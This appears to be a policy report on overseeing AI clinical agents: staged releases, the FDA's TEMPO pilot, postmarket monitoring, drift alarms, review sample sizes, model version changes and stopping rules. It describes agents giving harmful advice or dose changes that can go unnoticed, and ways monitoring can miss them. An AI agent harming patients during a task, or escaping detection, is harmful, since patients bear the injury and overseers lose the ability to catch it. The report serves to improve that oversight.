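Small stages are good at stopping a bad system. One that harmed 1 patient in 100 would almost certainly fail somewhere in the first 500. Small stages are poor at distinguishing a fairly safe system from a very safe one, but making them larger also has a drawback, because a stage of 3,000 that allowed no harmful prescriptions would hold back about a quarter of systems with a harmful prescription rate of 1 in 10,000.

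How much this matters depends on the drug. The worst common effect of an acne cream is irritated skin, so a state could reasonably accept that up to 0.6% of prescriptions might be wrong. For Doctronic's blood thinners, 250 reviewed cases without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%, more than six times the rate of severe prescribing errors that Avery and colleagues found in English general practice. Results from other drug classes help detect faults that affect every drug, such as misreading the patient's age. With 20 classes, Doctronic would have 5,000 reviewed cases, and a general fault affecting 1 in 1,000 cases would almost certainly have appeared, but a fault specific to blood thinners could still go unnoticed.

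The weekly samples would add evidence slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would see a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 prescriptions about once every 50 weeks.

Stages defined by patient numbers can also end too soon. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so the 500th patient could arrive before the first knows whether the cream has helped. A renewed drug might damage someone's kidneys over a similar period. A physician who reviews the prescription can judge only whether it looked right when it was issued. Setting a minimum time for each stage and following up every patient would solve much of this problem.

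### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA is running its own pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), with much less staging. It covers devices used in ACCESS, a Medicare programme launched in July 2026 that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions and rewards better outcomes. By August 21, the FDA had picked four companies, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The agency plans to take up to 40.

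| Company | Device | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS, which helps clinicians adjust drugs for adults with stage 2 high blood pressure | Yes |
| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy for depression or anxiety | Yes |
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program, which combines glucose readings with AI-driven advice | Not reported |
| SonderMind | An app for adults with depression or anxiety, used alongside therapy or drugs | Not reported |

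Limbic's agent talks to patients by phone, and a clinician oversees it, according to MedTech Dive. Both mental health products have exclusions. SonderMind's, for example, isn't for people who are suicidal or have psychosis.

TEMPO is enforcement discretion, not authorisation. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. For those uses, FDA intends not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation or the rules on investigational devices, which normally govern experiments on patients. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the unenforced requirements might include informed consent and ethics board review. The agency settles the details with each company. A company selling its device for the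 same use outside ACCESS would still need authorisation.

In return, companies must collect, monitor and report data on how the device performs in real care. The FDA suggests that applicants submit evidence of adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit, along with performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a plan for limiting risks. They would also propose interim reports, perhaps every six months, on harms, new risks and progress. The FDA expects each company to apply for authorisation eventually, using what it has learned.

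Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible, and a clinician must supervise care. The heart-failure agent would meet neither requirement, and heart failure is not an eligible condition. Whether HypertensionOS is low-risk depends heavily on the clinicians who use it, because a wrong change to a blood pressure drug can make someone faint.

The data may also be less informative than they look, because a performance goal is usually a fixed target with no comparison group. People tend to join a blood pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and many would have lower readings a few months later without any help. If average pressure fell by 8 points, nobody could tell how much of the fall the software caused. A company could estimate the software's effect by randomly assigning patients to start now or in three months.

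### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

TEMPO tests on a small scale an approach that the FDA is considering more broadly for generative AI. In its August discussion paper, the agency asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitored it more closely after release. A small experiment like TEMPO can become policy. Covington points out that the FDA authorised its first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so.

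The consultancy Innolitics makes the strongest case for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. A study before release tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and a company has to pay for it before earning anything, which can bankrupt it. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics therefore thinks the change would save manufacturers money and give the FDA more evidence. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it helps manufacturers through FDA review. But its point about unpredictable failures is sound, since no affordable trial will find a kidney injury that the agent causes in 1 patient in 1,000.

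The argument is much weaker for benefits and common harms. A trial with about 900 heart-failure patients in each group could show whether the agent keeps people out of hospital. Monitoring after release would struggle to show that, because once every patient has the agent there is nobody to compare them with. Regulators can't avoid accepting more uncertainty about rare harms, but accepting it about whether the agent works would mean giving up evidence that a trial could provide.

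Companies also have less reason to finish a study when the product is already on sale. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. The trial found no benefit, but its results came only in 2019, and the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Software is easier to withdraw because the manufacturer can switch it off everywhere in a day, but someone still has to decide to do it.

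Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already lets data collected after a device's release settle some questions about its effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks some of the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. If the agency couldn't compel the monitoring, patients would face the extra uncertainty without the protection that monitoring was meant to provide.

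Patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the paper, Reuter (2026) reported in November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and healthcare systems, warned in October that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful products or discourage investment. It wants the FDA to scale testing and monitoring to a device's actual risk, without abrupt jumps between categories. It also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence, which would help companies that want to avoid a full trial.

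The AMA, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Almost everyone in the debate could agree with that, but it leaves open how much uncertainty to accept.

The disagreements were sharper in 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor all kinds of AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, and medical groups thought reporting should be the manufacturers' job. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association was open to something like the exchange. It asked for flexibility with safeguards and suggested that detailed monitoring plans could help streamline clearance, as 24x7 reported.

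The companies' position in 2025 is hard to reconcile with an exchange of lighter review before release for monitoring afterwards. That exchange is defensible only if the monitoring is compulsory and somebody checks that it happens. A company that wanted lighter review but opposed compulsory monitoring would be asking patients to accept more risk with nothing in return.

### Who takes the early risk

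In a well-designed staged release, the first patients face less risk than later ones, because the risk rises each time physician review loosens. Under the stages that Becker's Hospital Review reported for Nolla, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Patient 101 is the first to rely on the AI alone, and after the 500th patient, there is only a small chance that a physician will ever see a given case. Patients therefore most need to know which stage they are in.

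Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients, before discussing a renewal, that they are dealing with generative AI, how their data will be used and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this before continuing. The agreement's disclosure rules don't require the company to tell them whether a physician will check the prescription first or how often physicians have overruled the AI, although either could reasonably change a patient's decision.

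Consent could be even weaker under TEMPO if the FDA chose not to enforce its consent rules. Those rules exist because patients in an experiment may assume that any treatment they are offered has already been shown to work. A Medicare patient who gets a call from Limbic's voice agent might well assume that the FDA has assessed it. A doctor could correct that assumption in two sentences, so saving time is a poor reason to omit the explanation.

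A patient who is harmed also needs a way to get compensation. Utah's agreement preserves her right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the state offices that signed the agreement. She would still have to prove that the AI's decision caused her injury, which would be difficult.

### When the alternative is no care

Delay can harm patients too. Healthesystems' *Utah Will Allow AI Prescription Renewal for Chronic Conditions* (2026) reports that Utah justified the Doctronic pilot partly by the harm people suffer when their drugs run out, and that the state noted renewals make up 80% of medication activity. A person who can't get an appointment for six weeks may stop taking a blood thinner and have a stroke, which nobody would record as a harm caused by the regulator's caution.

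The argument depends on what patients would do without the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people whose drugs run out come to serious harm, compared with 0.2% of those whose doctor renews the prescription. After 500 cases without serious harm, the AI's rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, it would reduce harm overall only if more than about 22% of its users would otherwise have gone without their drugs. It might easily meet that condition in a county with no doctors, but it might not in Salt Lake City.

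This seems to favour releasing an agent first where clinicians are scarcest. The people there have the most to gain, but they also have the least freedom to refuse and may be furthest from a hospital when the agent makes a mistake. There may also be too few local staff to review its work. A state could deal with part of this by having physicians review the work remotely.

Patients can also get much of the benefit before the AI acts alone. The advantages people had described to Utah by the spring included help in several languages, availability at any hour and a more thorough medical history, all while a clinician still authorised every renewal. Letting the AI act alone would mainly save clinicians' time, which matters a great deal where clinicians are scarce. But the state has to show that clinicians are the bottleneck before it can use their scarcity to justify removing them.

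## How would a regulator notice that a released system has failed or changed?

Suppose hundreds of clinics use the heart-failure agent, and an update makes it slightly more likely to raise diuretic doses in patients with low blood pressure, so more of these patients faint. The FDA usually learns of device problems from adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection.

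Somebody has to notice the harm and suspect the software before anyone files a report. A doctor in an emergency department would probably blame the diuretic for a faint, and may not know that an AI agent set the dose. Omissions are even less likely to be reported. A patient whose agent never ordered a blood test may notice nothing wrong for months.

Even a doctor who suspected the agent might hesitate to call one bad dose a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that tells a patient he has an 80% chance of a disease he turns out not to have. One in five such patients should be free of the disease, so this needn't be an error. If the software gave 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 had the disease, it would be badly wrong, but no individual report would show it. Similarly, if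 an agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 0.5% to 1%, each harmful action would look much like the earlier ones.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database for reports on AI devices the agency cleared between 2010 and 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports, of which 91% described malfunctions. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but their table suggests a lower figure, since its four largest product categories contain 82%.

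These counts are a poor measure of safety, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device. The glucose meter's maker may report problems more diligently than other makers do. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used that meter, but neither report gave any reason to think the meter was responsible. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

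Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports for medical devices in general, about 22% lacked the date and about 13% lacked the occupation. Without dates and places, an analyst can't easily tell whether a fault began after an update or affects only one kind of clinic.

Recalls are a second source of evidence about failures. A software recall often means that the manufacturer corrects the product rather than withdrawing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k)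 devices, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had higher odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest making clearances expire unless the manufacturer confirms that the device works.

In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (June 2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. To compare recalls with other signs of trouble, they looked for earlier problems in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

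| Where the researchers found reports | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Reports are a useful warning when they exist, but about half of the recalled devices had none. The researchers may have missed some reports because they matched records by product and company names.

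AI devices don't seem to fail especially often on these measures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. The software may be safer, or people may be worse at noticing when it is wrong, and the data don't show which. The studies also cover older kinds of AI, mostly for reading scans, not agents that run on language models.

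### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

A manufacturer can look for problems before anyone complains. WSGR, a law firm, lists three methods from the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper: repeating the agent's original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and setting alarms for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data or results. The manufacturer can also track patients' outcomes against a comparison group.

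| Method | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | A change in the agent | A change in the patients |
| Reviewing random cases | Harmful actions nobody predicted | Rare harms, and harms that appear later |
| Tracking outcomes | Whether patients are worse off | The cause |
| Drift alarms | Sudden changes, within days | Whether a change matters |

The cases for review have to be chosen at random, because staff will tend to choose the ones that already look odd. Two studies of an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics show how much selection matters. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a panel judged 4.2% of 1,000 outputs to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.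 The second panel saw only outputs that came with a red alert, so the lower figure may not mean that the tool improved.

The second study was also a randomised trial, so its researchers could compare outcomes. *From model failure to system harm* reports that, among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days about as often with the tool as without it. Outcomes can stay the same despite harmful advice because clinicians reject some of it and the tool corrects some of their mistakes. A regulator would have missed the harmful advice if it had tracked only outcomes, and might have concluded that patients were worse off if it had only reviewed cases.

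The comparison group could be patients at clinics that haven't adopted the agent yet. If faints among the agent's patients rose by half during a heatwave, the regulator could check whether faints had also risen at those clinics.

Drift alarms can detect a change in an agent's decisions without a clinician judging each case. Suppose the agent raised the dose in 30% of 1,000 decisions in June and 38% of 1,000 in July. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. Somebody would then have to find out whether the cause was sicker patients, a change in the clinics or a change in the agent.

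Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used a model to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care, so that nurses could contact them first. In mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which describes the case, notes that the same shift in a measurement with more influence on the model could have affected its predictions.

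An alarm on the inputs can't detect every kind of drift. If a new guideline lowered the recommended diuretic dose, the charts would look the same but the right answer would have changed. Statisticians call this concept drift. A manufacturer would need to follow the medical literature as well as its own data to notice it.

Radiologists already do some of this monitoring. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes monthly comparisons with other hospitals that use the same model, plus an annual human review. An alarm goes off if a result is several standard deviations from its usual average, or if many results in a row fall on the same side of that average. Investigators first look for ordinary causes, such as a new scanner or a temporary doctor who doesn't know the software. But the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only limited direct evidence on live monitoring,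 much of it from radiology.

### How many cases the reviewers need

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's actions were harmful when the regulator authorised it, and the manufacturer wants to detect a rise to 1%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of cases to review is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and set the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.005 and p₁ = 0.01,

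n = [(0.116 + 0.084) / 0.005]² ≈ 1,600

Reviewers would expect 8 harmful actions among 1,600 at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 harmful actions would come close to the intended standard, with about a 6% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting the rise.

A clinic with 1,000 dose changes a week that reviewed 5% of them would take 32 weeks to collect 1,600 reviews. If the rate of harmful changes had doubled at the start, the agent would by then have made about 160 extra harmful changes. Twenty such clinics could pool their reviews and finish in 11 days, but the agent would still have made about 160 extra harmful changes across them. To reduce that number, the clinics would have to review a larger share of dose changes. If they reviewed every one, it would fall to about 8.

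Rarer harms and smaller changes need far larger samples:

| Change in the rate of harmful actions | Cases to review | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 32 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 3 years |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 33,000 | 13 years |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 31 years |

These figures assume that the old rate is known and that reviewers are always right. If the manufacturer had to estimate the old rate from a second sample, it would need about 3,700 cases from each period to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%. If reviewers missed half of all harmful actions, the required sample would rise from 1,600 cases to 3,200. If they instead called 1% of harmless actions harmful, it would rise to about 4,100, which is a serious problem given how poorly clinicians agreed about harm in Chen and colleagues' pilot.

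Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a manufacturer ran a separate test each month, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring stronger evidence at each check reduces false alarms, but the manufacturer then needs more cases to detect a real rise. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that companies should monitor with formal statistical tests and state the tests' thresholds, instead of watching averages on a screen.

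More reviewers would not detect a delayed harm any sooner. If an agent's doses damaged kidneys after six months, a clinic making 1,000 dose changes a week would make 26,000 before the first damage was visible. The manufacturer might also have replaced the responsible version by then. It could look for earlier signs, such as small changes in kidney test results, but only if the patients had those tests.

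### When the agent itself changes

Both the manufacturer and the foundation model's supplier can change an agent without the clinic doing anything. Manufacturers know about their own changes, such as new instructions or new documents for the agent to retrieve, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that model suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose which tasks a new version performs worse on.

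The simplest protection is version pinning, which means using a fixed, dated version of the model. A general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a newer version at any time, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is meant to stay the same. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends recording the dated name and changing it only through a formal process.

A manufacturer can also test for silent changes by rerunning a set of saved prompts every night. If the Tuesday prompt normally gives "increase" in about 600 of 1,000 runs, chance will rarely move that count by more than about 30. A count of 700 would mean something had changed. The test covers only the prompts in the set, so the set should include the dangerous cases, such as low blood pressure and misleading old notes.

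Better average performance doesn't make an update safe. Suppose the old version handled 9,500 of 10,000 test charts correctly and the new one handles 9,700. The new version might have fixed 300 mistakes and introduced 100. If most of those 100 mistakes involved patients with low blood pressure, the update could be more dangerous than the old version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the model's confidence, that would identify the cases a model handled worse after an update, but no single sign worked across the tasks and updates it covered.

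The rate of new mistakes varies with the update and the task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured it when models judged search results. In one minor update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the rate was only 2.3%. Rates were generally higher when the prompt made the model follow a multi-step rubric, perhaps because a small change at one step can alter the final answer. This is a concern for agents, which also work in steps, although judging search results differs greatly from choosing doses.

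Pinning also has a drawback, because medicine changes while the model stays the same. A manufacturer could put new guidelines in the prompt, but the model might not follow them properly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), models recognised revised guidance 32 percentage points more often than they applied it in their recommendations. Telling them to prioritise the new guidance helped. A manufacturer therefore has to retest a pinned agent when the guidelines change, even though the model is the same.

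### Plans for changes nobody can foresee

The FDA's main tool for planned updates is the predetermined change control plan, like the one it authorised for UpDoc. The manufacturer has to list the changes and explain how it will test each one and assess the risks.

Such a plan works well for adding a type of insulin but badly for adopting a new foundation model, because the manufacturer can't describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will differ from the current one. Hall Render sees the same tension with changes to prompts and retrieval. The plan could instead specify the tests that any new model must pass, including separate limits on mistakes in high-risk groups of patients. But tests written for the old model may miss a fault that only the new one has, so a large change would justify another period of shadow deployment or of doctors approving each action.

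The FDA hasn't decided how much control it wants over changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Covington reports that the agency is also asking which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect a supplier's updates. A contract could require 90 days' notice, but a small device company may have little power to demand that of a supplier with millions of other customers.

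Another idea is a foundation model master file, through which the model's developer would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to in their applications without seeing it. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the FDA's files on drug ingredients. A company that makes gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

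A file might cover the model's training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The commitments about updates would probably be the most valuable part for monitoring, if they were binding. The file's confidentiality is a weakness, however, because the FDA might know about a flaw in the model that the device manufacturer doesn't.

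### Who should watch, and who should pay

In September 2025 the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real care. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on stored data aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and practices change. The FDA received more than 100 replies, and respondents disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring.

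AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which represent device companies, pointed out that manufacturers must already collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. However, complaints, like adverse event reports, depend on somebody noticing the problem first. Lenz adds that the existing quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but performance can drift without a design change.

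The Manufacturers Association also suggested that "locked" models, which don't learn from new data by themselves, might need no monitoring after release. The Clalit case is a good counterexample, because the shift was in the blood test data. A locked diuretic agent could likewise become more dangerous if a hospital began copying old notes into every chart.

The American Hospital Association argued that sellers must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, partly because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a black box. It warned that rural hospitals may lack the staff for monitoring and suggested federal grants. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific fields to its report forms, but wanted monitoring standards to exempt decision support tools that aren't defined as devices.

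The American College of Radiology (2025) proposed that taking part in a registry should count towards a manufacturer's monitoring duties. The College runs a registry, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the idea has merit because its registry compares a model's results at one site with national results. This can help show whether a problem comes from the hospital or the product. AMIA (2025), an association for medical informatics, also favoured sharing combined results between institutions, including what happened after updates.

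Patients asked for different measurements. MedTech Dive reported that Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, told the FDA that a device's mistake can lead to extra visits, extra tests or confusion about a changed care plan. None of these would normally appear in an adverse event report. Dan Noyes, who has a chronic condition and works on AI strategy, wanted companies to tell patients when they update a model.

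Manufacturers are better placed than hospitals to pay for the review. At five minutes a case, reviewing 1,600 cases takes about 133 hours, which is a small expense for a company that sells to hundreds of clinics but a large one for a rural hospital. The manufacturer also has the logs from every site. But it would profit from a favourable result, so somebody else should choose the cases and the reviewers. Hospitals would still have to supply the patient outcomes, because a manufacturer may never learn that a patient fainted.

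### Acting on a warning

A stopping rule, like the conditions in a staged release, should be written down in advance. For example, the rule might require a clinician to approve every dose once reviewers found 13 harmful actions in a batch of 1,600, and suspend the version if they found 20. If the rate of harmful actions had not changed, about one batch in 4,000 would reach 20 by chance. A single death that the agent probably caused might also trigger suspension.

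The regulator also needs the power to enforce the rule. Most device recalls in the United States are voluntary. The FDA can order one only if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. Patients could keep receiving the doses while the manufacturer disputed whether a rise from 0.5% to 1% met that standard. If the authorisation made the stopping rule binding, any dispute would be about whether reviewers had found 13 harmful actions, which is much easier to settle.

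An order to suspend a version works only if somebody knows where it is running. The manufacturer therefore needs a current list of which version each clinic uses, and a way to switch off one version without disabling the others. The American College of Radiology describes temporary rollback or suspension when safety is at risk, followed by a period of checks before full use resumes.

Rollback can be unsafe. The study of search results found that returning to an older model after a successful upgrade could introduce many more mistakes than the upgrade did. The supplier may also have retired the older model. A manufacturer should test rollback before it is needed, and keep the previous version available while the new one is on trial.

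Patients still need treatment while the agent is off. If a clinic had 1,000 patients who each needed one ten-minute dose decision a week, its clinicians would have about 167 extra hours of work a week. Freezing every dose would be dangerous for someone whose lungs were filling with fluid. A better fallback would have clinicians see the patients with the worst symptoms and readings first, and use a simple fixed rule to set doses for stable patients. Where local staff are scarce, the manufacturer may have to pay for remote clinicians. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to rehearse the switch to this fallback before release and measure how long patients wait for a dose.
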